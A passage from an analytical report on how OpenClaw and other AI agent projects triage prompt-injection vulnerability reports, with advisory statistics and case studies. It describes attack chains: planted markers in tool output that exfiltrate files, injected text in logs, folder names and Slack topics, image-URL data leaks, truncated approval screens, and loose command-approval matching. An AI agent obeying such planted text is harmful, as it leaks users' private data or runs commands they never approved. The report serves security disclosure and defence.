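A reader of OpenClaw's policy could still think the older, broader exclusion applies. In the list of reports that maintainers usually close, the entry on injection without a boundary bypass ends with "prompt injection is out of scope". The 23 February version already had that entry, and the maintainers did not change it when they narrowed the exclusion.

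The full list of exclusions has also grown, from three to 18. Some of the additions limit how much the narrower rule helps someone reporting an injection. For example, one excludes any report whose only claim is that a command ran directly on the user's computer while the sandbox was off.

### Applying the rule

Three invented reports show where the line falls.

| Report | Ruling | What would change the ruling |
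|---|---|---|
| An email persuades the assistant to send a stranger the user's travel plans, using a messaging tool the user had allowed | Out of scope, because no check failed | A tool rule forbade the message and OpenClaw sent it anyway |
| Planted text makes the assistant open a private file, although the user had confined its file tools to one folder | In scope, because a permission rule failed | The user had left that optional limit off |
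| A plugin steals passwords after the user installs it | Out of scope, because OpenClaw treats an installed plugin as trusted code | The plugin loaded without authorisation or escaped a restriction |

The first ruling is the hardest on users. The travel plans went to a stranger, which the user never wanted. But the maintainers cannot easily write code that distinguishes this message from the hundreds the user did want to send. They could require approval for every message, but that would protect users only as long as they read each one.

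In the second case, the outcome can depend on how the assistant read the file. The folder limit applies to OpenClaw's tools for reading and editing files. If planted text made the assistant read the same file with an ordinary shell command, the limit would not have failed, and the maintainers could reject the report even though the attacker had obtained the file.

A real advisory closely resembles the second case. OpenClaw lets the model change some of the gateway's settings but is supposed to protect the sensitive ones. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the maintainers kept the list of protected settings by hand, and it fell behind as they added new settings. OSV explains that a "prompt-injected" model could then make lasting changes to how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials. The flaw received a high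 severity score of 8.8. Prompt injection was only the first step of the attack, and the maintainers could fix the incomplete list.

The third ruling follows from how plugins work. They run inside the gateway with all of its privileges, so nothing checks an installed plugin's access to the user's files. In a July 2026 advisory, reproduced by GitLab, the maintainers again described installed plugins as trusted unless they cross a separate boundary. This is accurate, but it does little for a user who installs a weather plugin that steals data. The remedy in that case is to report the plugin to the marketplace so that it can be removed, not to change the gateway.

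### An accepted report about planted text

Advisory GHSA-jjgj-cpp9-cvpv is a harder test of the rule because it involves both planted text and a tool the user had chosen. An MCP server connected to OpenClaw could include a marker in its answers that made OpenClaw attach a file from the user's computer to an outgoing chat message. GitLab's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Local File Exfiltration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as 6.2 (medium) and lists version 2026.2.21 as the fix.

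Anmol Vats, who reported the flaw, had examined the version that was current on 19 February. The maintainers published the advisory two days later, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Local File Exfiltration* (2026). OpenHands and Cline had taken more than two days to send a first reply. GitHub added the advisory to its own database on 4 March. The flaw has no CVE.

The planted text in this case did not have to mislead the model, because OpenClaw's ordinary software read the marker and followed it. The maintainers could therefore fix the flaw without making any model more resistant to prompt injection, so treating it as a vulnerability fits the intent of the rule well.

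This case fits the rule's wording less well. Before attaching a file, OpenClaw checked whether it was in an approved folder, and Vats stressed that this check "works correctly". But the default list of approved folders included the computer's shared temporary folder, where other programs often leave passwords and keys. The maintainers had put the boundary in the wrong place, but the boundary itself had not failed. They accepted the report anyway.

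One of the four remedies Vats suggested was to replace the shared folder with a narrower one belonging to OpenClaw. The current policy describes such a folder as a security boundary, so a later report of a bypass would clearly be in scope.

The report also shows that the maintainers could be flexible about evidence. Vats identified the relevant lines of code and explained at length why the flaw was not a duplicate, much as the policy would soon require. But he demonstrated the flaw by copying the relevant functions into a separate script that ran without OpenClaw installed. The policy now requires a demonstration against the latest version, and a strict reading of that requirement might have excluded his report.

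OpenCode's maintainers would probably have ruled a similar report out of scope, as they did with Pillar's. OpenClaw's decision is better, because few people who connect a server would expect its answers to select files on the computer and send them to a chat channel.

### "Nothing is out of scope"

OpenClaw's trust site seems to contradict all of this. OpenClaw lists prompt injection there as a risk, along with "indirect injection" through web pages, emails and documents, and adds that such attacks "aren't theoretical". Under the heading "Scope", it writes, "Nothing is out of scope."

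The sentence introduces a list of products and activities: the gateway, the desktop and phone apps, the ClawHub marketplace for add-ons, the documentation, and the maintainers' own procedures. In the site's questions and answers, the same phrase follows a statement that all the applications are included. It therefore describes which parts of OpenClaw the security programme covers, whereas the policy defines which findings the maintainers will treat as vulnerabilities.

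OpenClaw can include prompt injection in its threat model without counting injection alone as a vulnerability. The project keeps this public document, which lists dangers and defences, in a separate "trust" repository, and anyone may propose changes to it. A researcher who has found a new injection technique but no failed security check could contribute it there. The roadmap on the project's site also includes detecting injection attempts and requiring "explicit approval for sensitive actions".

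So the two pages do not conflict over prompt injection. But the slogan is a poor choice, because a researcher who reads it first and then has a report closed as out of scope will reasonably feel misled.

The policy and the trust site do conflict on two other points, the first of which is payment. Under the policy, OpenClaw has no bug bounty and "no budget for paid reports", and the maintainers ask people to help by sending code changes. On the trust site, the project promises to consider bounties for serious findings case by case. Reporters should assume they will not get paid. The lack of a bounty removes the incentive that Stenberg blamed for junk reports at curl, but Steinberger has noticed another, which is that every CVE against such a famous project is "a career trophy".

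The second conflict is more serious because it concerns what protects a new user. According to the trust site, OpenClaw by default denies commands that are not on an approved list and asks the user about them. According to the documentation, the default for a single user is to run commands on the computer without an approval prompt. The trust site may be out of date, but a researcher who relied on it would report an unapproved command as a failed check, and the maintainers would reply that the check was never turned on.

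Unlike the policy, the trust site also sets targets for answering reports and fixing flaws. For a critical flaw, the project aims to respond within 24 hours and release a fix within seven days. For a medium one, it aims to respond within five days and release a fix within 90. Reporters should get an update at least every 14 days. By comparison, Rehberger's messages to OpenHands went unanswered for months.

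### The case for the rule

The rule mainly helps by reserving the maintainers' time for problems they can solve. Steinberger writes that dealing with a security advisory used to mean stopping all other work, which was annoying five times a year and impossible "fifteen times a day". By 30 April 2026, the maintainers had closed 746 of 1,309 reports as invalid. Steinberger describes the policy as a "triage tool, not a magical sandbox", which maintainers can cite when closing a bad report.

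Injection-only reports would be especially burdensome to accept, because each rewording of a successful message could become a new report, and none would lead to a code change that fixed the problem. Through this rule, OpenClaw asks researchers to look instead for places where its software fails to contain a misled model, which is close to what David C advises.

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists recurring causes, including permissions that were lost as an agent's request passed through several steps, and code that checked one resource but then acted on another. A model misled by prompt injection could exploit errors like these, which programmers know how to fix.

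How easily text misleads the assistant depends heavily on the model, which OpenClaw's maintainers did not train. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page cites a contest with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rates for harmful actions alone would be higher. According to the same page, attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80% of the time.

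A public test also supports this. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to extract a secret file. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never revealed the secret. Irarrázaval attributes much of this to the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and suspects that a smaller one would have done worse. The test was easier than real use because the owner had told the assistant not to reply to emails and had explicitly warned it against revealing that file. The assistant also inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise.

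### The case against it

A user whose private messages end up with a stranger suffers the same harm whether or not a permission check failed. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that studies attack techniques, investigated several OpenClaw incidents in the first weeks after the project became famous and found that direct and indirect prompt injection were among the common techniques. Because OpenClaw's rule keeps prompt injection alone out of the advisories, users don't get automatic alerts about it either.

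It isn't obvious what users would learn from such an alert, though. They would have no safe version to install, and OpenClaw's documentation already has the useful advice, which is to run risky tools in a sandbox, keep secrets out of the assistant's reach, and have a separate agent with no powerful tools summarise untrusted text. But users have to find this advice and act on it.

The more damaging criticism is that the maintainers decide which checks exist. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. According to the documentation, the approval prompts are too, which the maintainers describe as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". If instructions on a web page cause an assistant with these settings to delete the user's files, no check has failed, because none was on. Users with the least protection are therefore the least likely to have a valid report. Taken to an extreme, the rule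 would let the maintainers reduce the number of recognized vulnerabilities by switching protections off.

In February, the paper *Agents of Chaos* described how 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad access to the command line and used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". He is right that disabling guardrails makes a test less representative, but running without a sandbox doesn't, because OpenClaw doesn't use one by default.

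The policy has a similar gap in how it treats memory. OpenClaw stores the assistant's memory in ordinary files, and the maintainers reason that anyone who can edit those files must already control the computer. But the assistant edits them too, and text from strangers can influence what it writes. In Irarrázaval's test, it wrote its suspicion about the security exercise into its memory after about 500 emails. That note was harmless, but a planted instruction in the same files could affect the assistant long after the original email, and it would probably still count as injection alone under the rule.

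The temporary-folder case suggests a better rule, which wouldn't require the maintainers to issue an advisory every time someone fools a model. OpenClaw did not need access to the whole folder to send pictures and recordings, so the maintainers treated the broader default as a flaw. They could apply the same standard to other defaults. Running commands is central to what OpenClaw does, but running every command unsandboxed and without approval is a choice. If a report shows that this default makes a simple injection dangerous, the maintainers can change it. The policy already allows for "defense-in-depth hardening" in response to some reports that don't count as vulnerabilities. The maintainers should at least handle reports of unsafe defaults this way and publish their decisions.

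## OpenClaw's public record: who reported, what was accepted and what was closed

OpenClaw says its maintainers had received 1,309 security reports by 30 April 2026, of which they had published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. The other 28 were presumably still under review. About 98% of the reports had received a decision, whereas private reports to OpenHands and Cline went unanswered for weeks or months.

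It is harder to tell whether the decisions were right, because the advisories are published but the rejected reports remain private. Three academic groups have analysed what is public, but none set out to study how OpenClaw treats prompt injection reports, so their figures need careful reading.

### What the three studies counted

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories dated from 31 January to 15 April by the part of OpenClaw that contained the flaw and the kind of attack it allowed. The paper describes the advisories as "filed", but the number fits OpenClaw's count of published advisories, which reached 535 about two weeks later. The study therefore covers reports that the maintainers accepted.

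For *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 602 advisories published by 15 May to test whether automated scanners could have found the flaws. The test required the code as it stood just before each fix. They could not trace the fix for 130 advisories, and another 26 involved no code in the languages they were scanning, which left 446.

Those 130 are more than a fifth of the total, and a user trying to check what the maintainers had changed might have had the same difficulty. The maintainers may still have fixed all of these flaws. The researchers took the links between advisories and fixes from the OSV database, which may have been missing some.

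In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied public complaints instead of advisories. They collected 358 GitHub issues that carried OpenClaw's security label. Two people read each issue, and a third settled disagreements. The team kept 180 issues that described a concrete problem; 43 were open and 137 were closed. They also gathered more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026, used two language models to select 1,218 candidates, and kept 162 after reading them.

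Both samples probably miss a lot. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, and OpenClaw (2026) cites numbers above 52,000 in its May release notes. The 358 labelled issues are a tiny share of that, and the study would miss a complaint about a misled assistant if nobody had labelled it.

The researchers rechecked 200 Reddit posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant. Finding none in a sample of that size is still compatible with a miss rate of about 1.5%. Across some 24,000 rejected posts, that could mean 360 missed posts, more than twice as many as they kept. Akhond and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds.

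They also did not test whether the reported problems were real vulnerabilities. An issue or post counts as evidence that someone reported a weakness, even if a mistake in that person's own settings caused it.

### Almost six advisories a day

The 602 advisories appeared over 105 days, an average of almost six a day. Suwansathit and colleagues divide the first 470 into three waves. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit and appeared over 17 days, about four a day. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, more than 12 a day, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group. The remaining 247 appeared over a month and a half, about five a day.

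OpenClaw was poorly prepared to handle security reports. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agent systems, found that the project had no security response team in January and February. Steinberger also made every release himself until another employee joined him.

OpenClaw later wrote that the number of incoming reports had "dropped significantly". Published advisories also became less frequent after the peak in late February. Combined counts from several sources show about 65 new advisories in the second half of April and 67 in the first half of May, or a little over four a day. These counts are only a rough guide to incoming reports, because an advisory may come out weeks after the original report.

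By April, OpenClaw had published several hundred advisories, but Li and colleagues found just over 100 advisories and just over 10 CVEs listed on public third-party trackers. They describe a "burst" of nine tracker entries between 18 and 21 March, though at the average rate for that spring, the project would have published about 20 advisories in those four days.

The flaw recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-28449* (2026) also has a GitHub advisory number, so anyone who adds the CVE and GitHub advisory lists together counts it twice. Many of OpenClaw's advisories have no CVE, so a CVE count leaves them out. A total for OpenClaw's vulnerabilities is of little use unless its author says which list it came from.

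### Eleven advisories about text the model reads

Suwansathit and colleagues found that the gateway and the connections to messaging services accounted for half of the 470 advisories. Very few concerned the text that OpenClaw gives to the model.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16.4% |
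| Tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and other add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The maintainers' rule that prompt injection alone is not a vulnerability keeps most such reports out of the advisories, so the 2.3% figure doesn't measure the share of OpenClaw's security problems that prompt injection causes. Nobody outside the project knows how many reports the maintainers have rejected for this reason. If it were one in ten of the 746 invalid reports, that would be about 75, nearly seven times as many as the 11 in the table.

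The classification also obscures injection in other rows, because it groups flaws by the part of the program that failed. Planted text can be the first step in exploiting a flaw in any row. For example, the connections to messaging services check whose messages may reach the assistant. If that check fails, a stranger can send planted text directly to the model, but the advisory is listed under messaging.

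The file leak that Anmol Vats reported in February probably belongs in another row too. It began with text from an outside tool, but the error was in how OpenClaw chose files to attach. Suwansathit and colleagues also describe a malicious add-on that attacked entirely through instructions the model read, but they count it as a problem with how add-ons are distributed.

The advisories understate that problem even more. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857 on the ClawHub marketplace, and later reports put the total at 1,184, according to Li and colleagues. Only 28 advisories concern add-ons. This is consistent with the maintainers treating installed plugins as trusted code, but a user's risk depends on both malicious add-ons and the flaws that advisories cover.

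Zhang and colleagues don't provide a count of prompt injection, because they deliberately left out failures that depend on the model's judgement. The most common type of flaw they found was a way around a permission check, with 77 of the 446 advisories. Akhond and colleagues classed 16.7% of the weaknesses they identified as "injection", but that category includes ordinary failures to check input. It isn't a count of prompt injection either, so it doesn't show that the problem is much bigger than 2.3%.

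The share of accepted flaws involving the model's text hardly changed as OpenClaw revised its policy. It was 5 of 190 (2.6%) in a February count, when the maintainers still excluded prompt injection without qualification for most of the month. Of the 280 advisories added by mid-April, six (2.1%) involved the model's text. Narrowing the exclusion did not lead to a rush of accepted injection reports, probably because the maintainers had already been making exceptions.

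### Injection flaws that the maintainers accepted

One such exception is the flaw that let a stranger plant text in OpenClaw's logs for an AI system to read later. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), the stranger could do this without logging in, as long as they could reach the gateway.

The security firm Eye Security, which published its own account of the finding, tried this in a test environment. OpenClaw's assistant detected the planted text, raised an alert and refused to act on it. The firm acknowledged that it was unable to run commands. The maintainers still fixed the logging in pull request 15592 and released the change in version 2026.2.13.

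OpenClaw accepted an injection report in which the attack failed, although its policy excludes many in which the attack works. Accepting it was reasonable because another model might have followed the same text, and the program should not have let a stranger write so freely into its logs, regardless of what the model did next.

A day later, the maintainers accepted a report of a second flaw of this kind. OpenClaw copied the name of the user's working folder into the system prompt without sanitizing it, so someone could give the model instructions through a folder's name. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as 8.6, or high.

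The Slack flaw, in which OpenClaw copied a channel's topic into the same prompt, received a low score of 3.7. The two flaws are similar, and their scores differ largely because the folder flaw was assumed to give an attacker full control over the user's data and system, and the Slack flaw only limited access. The scores also use different versions of CVSS. Despite the Slack flaw's low score, its title in OSV includes "Remote Code Execution", one of the most serious outcomes a flaw can have. There is little reason for a user who sorts the advisories by severity to find one of these flaws near the top and the other near the bottom.

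The maintainers kept accepting such reports after they narrowed the exclusion. On 9 April, for example, GitLab listed an advisory about output from background tasks, which OpenClaw could pass to the model as a trusted system message. Text planted in that output might then influence the assistant's later work. The advisory describes OpenClaw as a local assistant controlled by one user, so the maintainers were not promising to protect strangers who share an installation from each other.

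In all four cases, OpenClaw's code had put untrusted text where the model, or a person's debugging tool, was likely to trust it. A researcher deciding whether to report an injection could check whether the program gave the text more authority than its author should have had. The maintainers are likely to accept the report if it did, but probably won't if the assistant simply read a web page and trusted it.

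### Reports that the maintainers rejected

By the end of April, OpenClaw's maintainers had rejected 87% of the reports rated critical, compared with 54% of all other reports. Of the 109 critical reports shown on GitHub, they had published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. The difference in rejection rates may be partly an artefact, because any critical report that the maintainers accepted but gave a lower rating would no longer appear among the 109.

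Steinberger lists the arguments he saw most often in bad reports. Some reporters argued that the agent must be vulnerable to remote code execution because it runs commands. Others reported that plugins execute code, that a mode labelled dangerous is unsafe, or that someone who already holds the access token can misuse it. A maintainer would understandably close a report about token misuse. The remote code execution argument is closer to an injection-only report, because the harm depends on who persuaded the agent to run the command.

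None of his examples mentions prompt injection, and OpenClaw does not publish its rejected reports, so outsiders cannot see why a maintainer closed any particular private report about injection. They can read only the general reason in OpenClaw's policy, that the report showed no way past a security boundary. "Invalid" is the maintainers' own verdict, and no independent reviewer has checked a sample of the 746.

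Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support for the maintainers. They wrote scanning rules specifically for agents like OpenClaw, then tested them on advisories published after the rules were finished. With these rules added, one scanner flagged the affected files for 67% of the advisories, up from 22%, and another for 75%, up from 14%.

But when the researchers ran the improved scanners on OpenClaw's current code, each produced about 3,500 alerts. They checked 25 alerts from each scanner, and only three of the 25 in each case matched the pattern the rule was written to find. The samples are small, but if that rate held, forwarding every alert from one scanner would send the maintainers about 3,000 false reports. OpenClaw's demand for a working demonstration is a sensible defence against this.

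### Who sent the reports

The three studies classify flaws but not the people who found them, so there is no reliable breakdown of OpenClaw's reporters. GitHub advisories usually credit an account, which may identify an individual such as Vats but doesn't show whether that person was working for a company, hoping to be hired by one, or passing on something an AI system had found.

A few people may have contributed much of the record. The coordinated audit in early February accounts for 73 of the 470 advisories, or about 16%. Suwansathit and colleagues believe that a broader group of researchers was contributing by March and April.

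Besides Eye Security, the security company Imperva tested OpenClaw against several kinds of prompt injection and disclosed its findings to the project. Imperva found that instructions invisible to the user could lead the assistant to run an attacker's code. Security Boulevard carries a copy of Imperva's report, *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* (2026).

Imperva wrote that each instruction "crossed the trust boundary into the authenticated user context". OpenClaw asks reporters for this kind of argument in its policy. If OpenClaw's code gave a stranger's text the user's authority, the findings resemble the Slack flaw and the maintainers should accept them. If the text stayed in an ordinary message and the model followed it anyway, the maintainers could classify the same attack as prompt injection alone, even though its result was serious.

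People inside the project find other flaws. OpenClaw's maintainers run several scanners on proposed changes, and OpenAI has given them a tool that searches for vulnerabilities. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers and direct contact with its own security team. When these people catch a flaw before a release, users are never exposed to it and the project has no reason to publish an advisory. The public record therefore undercounts the flaws that insiders find.

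A CVE record can also name a company that did not find the flaw. VulnCheck, a security firm, assigned the number CVE-2026-28449, which is an administrative task. The advisory's credits are the better place to look for the reporter.

Ordinary users are the hardest group to trace. In a help-forum thread called *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, one user described a message containing a fake system notice with an instruction for the assistant to read a particular file. The assistant identified the notice as fake and ignored it, but this was the second attempt that day. The user suspected that the notice had come through forwarded email and asked how to filter such messages.

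The thread is marked as solved, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed OpenClaw. Under the project's policy, the user had little to report, because the assistant had behaved well and no check had failed. But the record consists mostly of researchers' tests and contains few possible attacks on real users, and none of the three studies would have counted this one.

### Four public issues and their outcomes

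Akhond and colleagues use four public issues to illustrate how OpenClaw's problems relate to the protections that users recommend. They describe each issue in a sentence or two but do not give its author, date or any pull request that resolved it. They report a fix for two of the four.

Issue 27697 is the one most clearly about prompt injection. OpenClaw recorded too little of what the assistant did, so people had trouble detecting an injection or working out afterwards what had happened. The fix added more logging and made actions easier to trace. This solved the problem in the issue and would give users a better chance of noticing an injection, but planted text could mislead the model as easily as before.

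Issue 23939 was that users could not see clearly enough what the assistant was about to do. The fix added a screen that shows pending actions and requires explicit approval.

A later advisory, from 2 July, shows why a display like this needs to be accurate. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes an approval screen that could cut off a very long command. The user might approve the harmless beginning without seeing the rest, and OpenClaw would run all of it. There is no stated connection between this flaw and issue 23939, but the maintainers treated the misleading display as a vulnerability, which is consistent with their view that approvals are a real security check.

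Issue 24152 concerned data that could pass from one messaging channel to another. Akhond and colleagues cite it in favour of stricter separation but do not make clear what the maintainers changed. The OpenClaw release notes from May include a new setting that lets a user restrict an individual agent to sending messages within the current conversation, but they do not connect the setting to the issue.

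That option reduces leaks and also widens the range of injection reports the maintainers have to accept. If a misled assistant messaged a stranger despite the setting, a rule would have failed and the report would be in scope. The same applies to each optional restriction the maintainers add, but only for reports from users who turn it on.

The last of the four, issue 22226, involved OpenClaw running in a container with several agents. OpenClaw's network settings, its test for local connections and its system for approving new devices interacted in a way that disrupted secure communication between the agents. Akhond and colleagues do not report how the issue ended.

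The history is clearer for a similar problem, in which the gateway refused connections from OpenClaw's own helper agents because it treated them as unapproved devices. A contributor's pull request 30801, *fix(gateway): skip device pairing for local backend self-connections*, let these connections skip device approval if they came from the same computer and had a valid password or token. The change closed issue 30740.

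In that case, the fix relaxed a check that had been too strict. Akhond and colleagues do not sort the 137 closed issues by reason for closure, so their total does not show how many vulnerabilities the maintainers fixed.

Some closures may not reflect a person's decision. OpenClaw uses a bot called ClawSweeper to help sort its issues and pull requests, and has kept a public record of the bot's work since 1 May in the *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026). To find out why each issue was closed, a reader would have to check its comments and any linked code change.

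### What users fear and what becomes an issue

A typical Reddit post about security problems covers more than one worry, while a typical GitHub issue describes a single fault. Akhond and colleagues matched each complaint to standard categories of software weakness and found 329 matches in 162 Reddit posts (about two per post) and 192 in 180 GitHub issues (about one per issue).

The Reddit posts tend to be about what could happen to the person using the assistant. One user complained that OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another's assistant got stuck overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours, which the user would have had to pay for. Others worried about passwords in plain text files and gateways that anyone on the internet could reach.

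On Reddit, people discussing prompt injection fear that an email, web page or document will take control of the assistant, while GitHub issues in the same broad category are more often about specific code that failed to check its input. The size of this difference is unclear because Akhond and colleagues combine the two sources in their category totals.

The user whose assistant sent unwanted messages knew what had happened but not why. Planted text may have misled the model, a permission check may have failed, or the user may have granted broader access than intended during installation. OpenClaw's maintainers would treat these causes differently, and only the failed check is clearly a vulnerability. To write an acceptable report, the user would first have to find the cause, which affected people usually want the maintainers to do.

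The maintainers could narrow this gap with a simple form for users who have been harmed and don't know the cause. The form would bring in many mistaken reports, a serious drawback for a project that has already closed hundreds. But a volunteer could look for patterns without treating each report as a claimed vulnerability, and better logs, like those requested in issue 27697, would make this easier.

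Reddit is not a reliable guide to actual attacks either, because some posters were describing things that could happen or repeating news about other people's installations. The 162 posts are useful mainly as evidence of what worries people enough to write about it. They make up less than 1% of the posts collected, so most discussion of OpenClaw was about something else.

### What users recommend

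Akhond and colleagues read 462 comments that a language model had picked out from the same Reddit threads, and found specific recommendations in 315 of them. They extracted 543 suggestions and sorted them into seven groups.

| Suggested protection | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Give the assistant only the access it needs | 27% |
| Run it in a container or on a separate machine | 17% |
| Record and monitor what it does | 14% |
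| Check add-ons before trusting them | 12% |
| Keep passwords and keys out of its reach | 10% |
| Require a person's approval for risky actions | 10% |
| Limit its exposure to the network | 10% |

These figures measure popularity, and the researchers did not test whether the advice works. Still, most of it would help against prompt injection even if the model remained easy to mislead. One commenter recommended giving the assistant its own GitHub token that could only propose changes. Planted text could then make it propose a bad change, but a person would have to accept the change before it damaged the project.

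None of the seven groups is mainly about making the model harder to fool. Like OpenClaw's maintainers, the users assume that someone will eventually fool it, and they look to other parts of the system for protection.

They disagree about who should set up these protections. Akhond and colleagues argue that users keep recommending them to each other because OpenClaw does not build in enough of them, and that the project should make them the default. This is persuasive for some of the protections, such as the sandbox and approval system, which OpenClaw already has. The maintainers could turn these on for new users and let experienced users turn them off.

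Other protections depend on knowledge that the maintainers don't have. Only the user knows which email account is safe to connect, or whether a work password is stored on the same computer. The program can prompt for these decisions during installation, but the user has to make them. Even well-designed defaults have drawbacks. The OpenClaw project admits that some of its security changes have already removed features for regular users, mostly to prevent attacks that people who run the assistant alone would never face.

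## How projects backed by a foundation or a large company handled similar reports

OpenClaw had to set up its security process while hundreds of reports were arriving. Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, could use an existing process because it belongs to the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects. Large companies also have security teams, reporting platforms and money for bounties. Some of their agents, such as Google's Gemini CLI, are open source, but outsiders cannot read the code to check a fix in closed ones such as OpenAI's Codex desktop app.

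### Eclipse Theia: one report, three CVEs

Piotr Ryciak found four related flaws in Theia's AI features. Two let an attacker give the model instructions, either through the names of files and folders or through template files that Theia loaded automatically. The other two let a misled model do harm. Theia's chat window loaded images from any address, as in OpenHands and Cline, and if a project's own settings had turned confirmation off, Theia could run a command without asking. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features*, a victim only had to download a malicious project, open it and send a chat message. The report came with four demonstrations, one for each combination of injection and harm.

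The Foundation gave at least three of the four flaws their own CVEs. Two of these treat prompt injection itself as the vulnerability. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-44688 (GCVE-0-2026-44688)* (2026) covers the file and folder names, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-46580* (2026) covers the templates. OpenClaw's written rule doesn't clearly cover either, although its maintainers accepted a very similar flaw involving folder names. In both Theia flaws, the program gave a stranger's text too much authority, which the developers could correct without changing the model.

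The template flaw also received a higher severity score than the image leak, 8.4 against 6.7. This makes sense because an attacker who controls the model's standing instructions can steal data or run commands, while the image leak only allows data theft.

The Foundation is one of the bodies authorised to assign CVEs, so the Theia team did not have to ask an outsider. A project fills in a form, which stays confidential while the Foundation reserves a number, and makes a second request when it is ready to publish. The form, visible in the Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Data Exfiltration via Markdown Image Rendering in AI Chat*, lets developers apply before they have fixed the flaw and leave blank any field they need help with, which is useful for those who have never written an advisory.

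MITRE's *CVE-2026-22551* (2026) shows that the Foundation reserved the number for the image flaw on 22 May 2026 and published the record on 18 June, the same day as the other two. The record credits Ryciak as the finder, and a reader can follow links from it to the form, the original report, the public issue and the pull request with the fix. Researchers could not find such a trail for many of OpenClaw's advisories. But the record does not date Ryciak's report, so it doesn't show whether Theia answered faster than OpenHands, which left the same kind of flaw unfixed for 148 days.

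The fix, in version 1.71.0, turns off Theia's AI features in any project the user has not marked as trusted. This is a safer default for people who open unfamiliar code. The record describes it only as a change that "mitigates the documented attack chain" and does not mention any limit on images, so the attack may still work once the user trusts the project. Anyone who wants the AI features has a reason to do that, and a trusted project can still contain text from strangers, such as a contributor's file or a copied library.

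### The same flaw in OpenAI's Codex app

OpenAI made the narrower and stronger fix. Its Codex desktop app for macOS also loaded images from addresses the model wrote, so text planted in an email or another connected source could make it leak passwords, source code and other private data. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) states that the fixed version no longer loads remote images in the model's replies. A year earlier, Rehberger had asked OpenHands and Cline for a similar fix that would still allow images from trusted sites.

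OpenAI can also assign CVEs for its own products. It reserved the CVE number for this flaw on 6 July 2026 and published the record six minutes later. The fixed version's number, 26.527.31326, seems to include a date in late May. If it does, users had more than five weeks to update before the details came out. The record doesn't give the date of the first report.

Outsiders can read Theia's fix but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's app is closed source. This matters less than it would for most flaws, since a tester can check whether the app still loads an image.

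Two people, both credited in the record, found the Codex flaw independently. PromptArmor, a security company, described a similar leak in which a hostile email misled Codex while it was sorting a user's inbox. The company wrote to OpenAI on 21 April, and OpenAI asked for more details on 6 May. PromptArmor says OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

OpenAI also should have known about this kind of flaw before it released the app. Willison (2024) had listed earlier examples in ChatGPT, two Google products, Amazon Q and the writing tool Writer.com, and described how GitHub fixed the problem by blocking images from untrusted sites. OpenAI therefore repeated in 2026 a mistake that researchers had found in ChatGPT at least two years earlier. Its security staff could fix the flaw well, but they evidently had no check to stop a new product from shipping with it.

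### Gemini CLI and the sandbox that was off

Google released Gemini CLI, its open-source coding agent for the command line, in June 2025. The security company Tracebit reported a serious flaw two days later. Gemini CLI asked users before running a command, but they could approve a command for the rest of the session. It was too loose in matching later commands to that approval, so text planted in a project could make it run a command the user hadn't approved. A second flaw could hide that command from the user.

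ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool* quotes Tracebit's co-founder Sam Cox, who called the check "inadequate as a security control". Google evidently agreed that the check should work as a security control. According to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*, Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June and Google released the fix on 25 July, 28 days later. Tracebit confirmed that the new version prompted the user about every command in a request, including one that followed an approved command.

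OpenCode's maintainers might have rejected the same report, because their policy excludes ways around permission prompts as "sandbox escapes". Google's response was better for users, but it was hardly faster than that of Anomaly, the small company that makes OpenCode. Anomaly took 30 days to fix the sign-in flaw that Pillar Security reported, even though it had ruled that report out of scope.

Google also defended its design, telling reporters that the tool's security model was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing" and that anyone who "chooses not to use sandboxing" would see a permanent warning in red. Tracebit pointed out that the tool ran without a sandbox by default. Most people running it that way had therefore probably not chosen to.

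OpenClaw also runs unsandboxed by default, and its maintainers also point users to the sandbox. Google could have afforded to build a safer default, so a lack of money does not explain why agents run unsandboxed. A sandbox makes an agent harder to install and stops it from using some of the programs and files on the computer, which is a nuisance for people trying the agent for the first time.

### Three repository agents and three bounties

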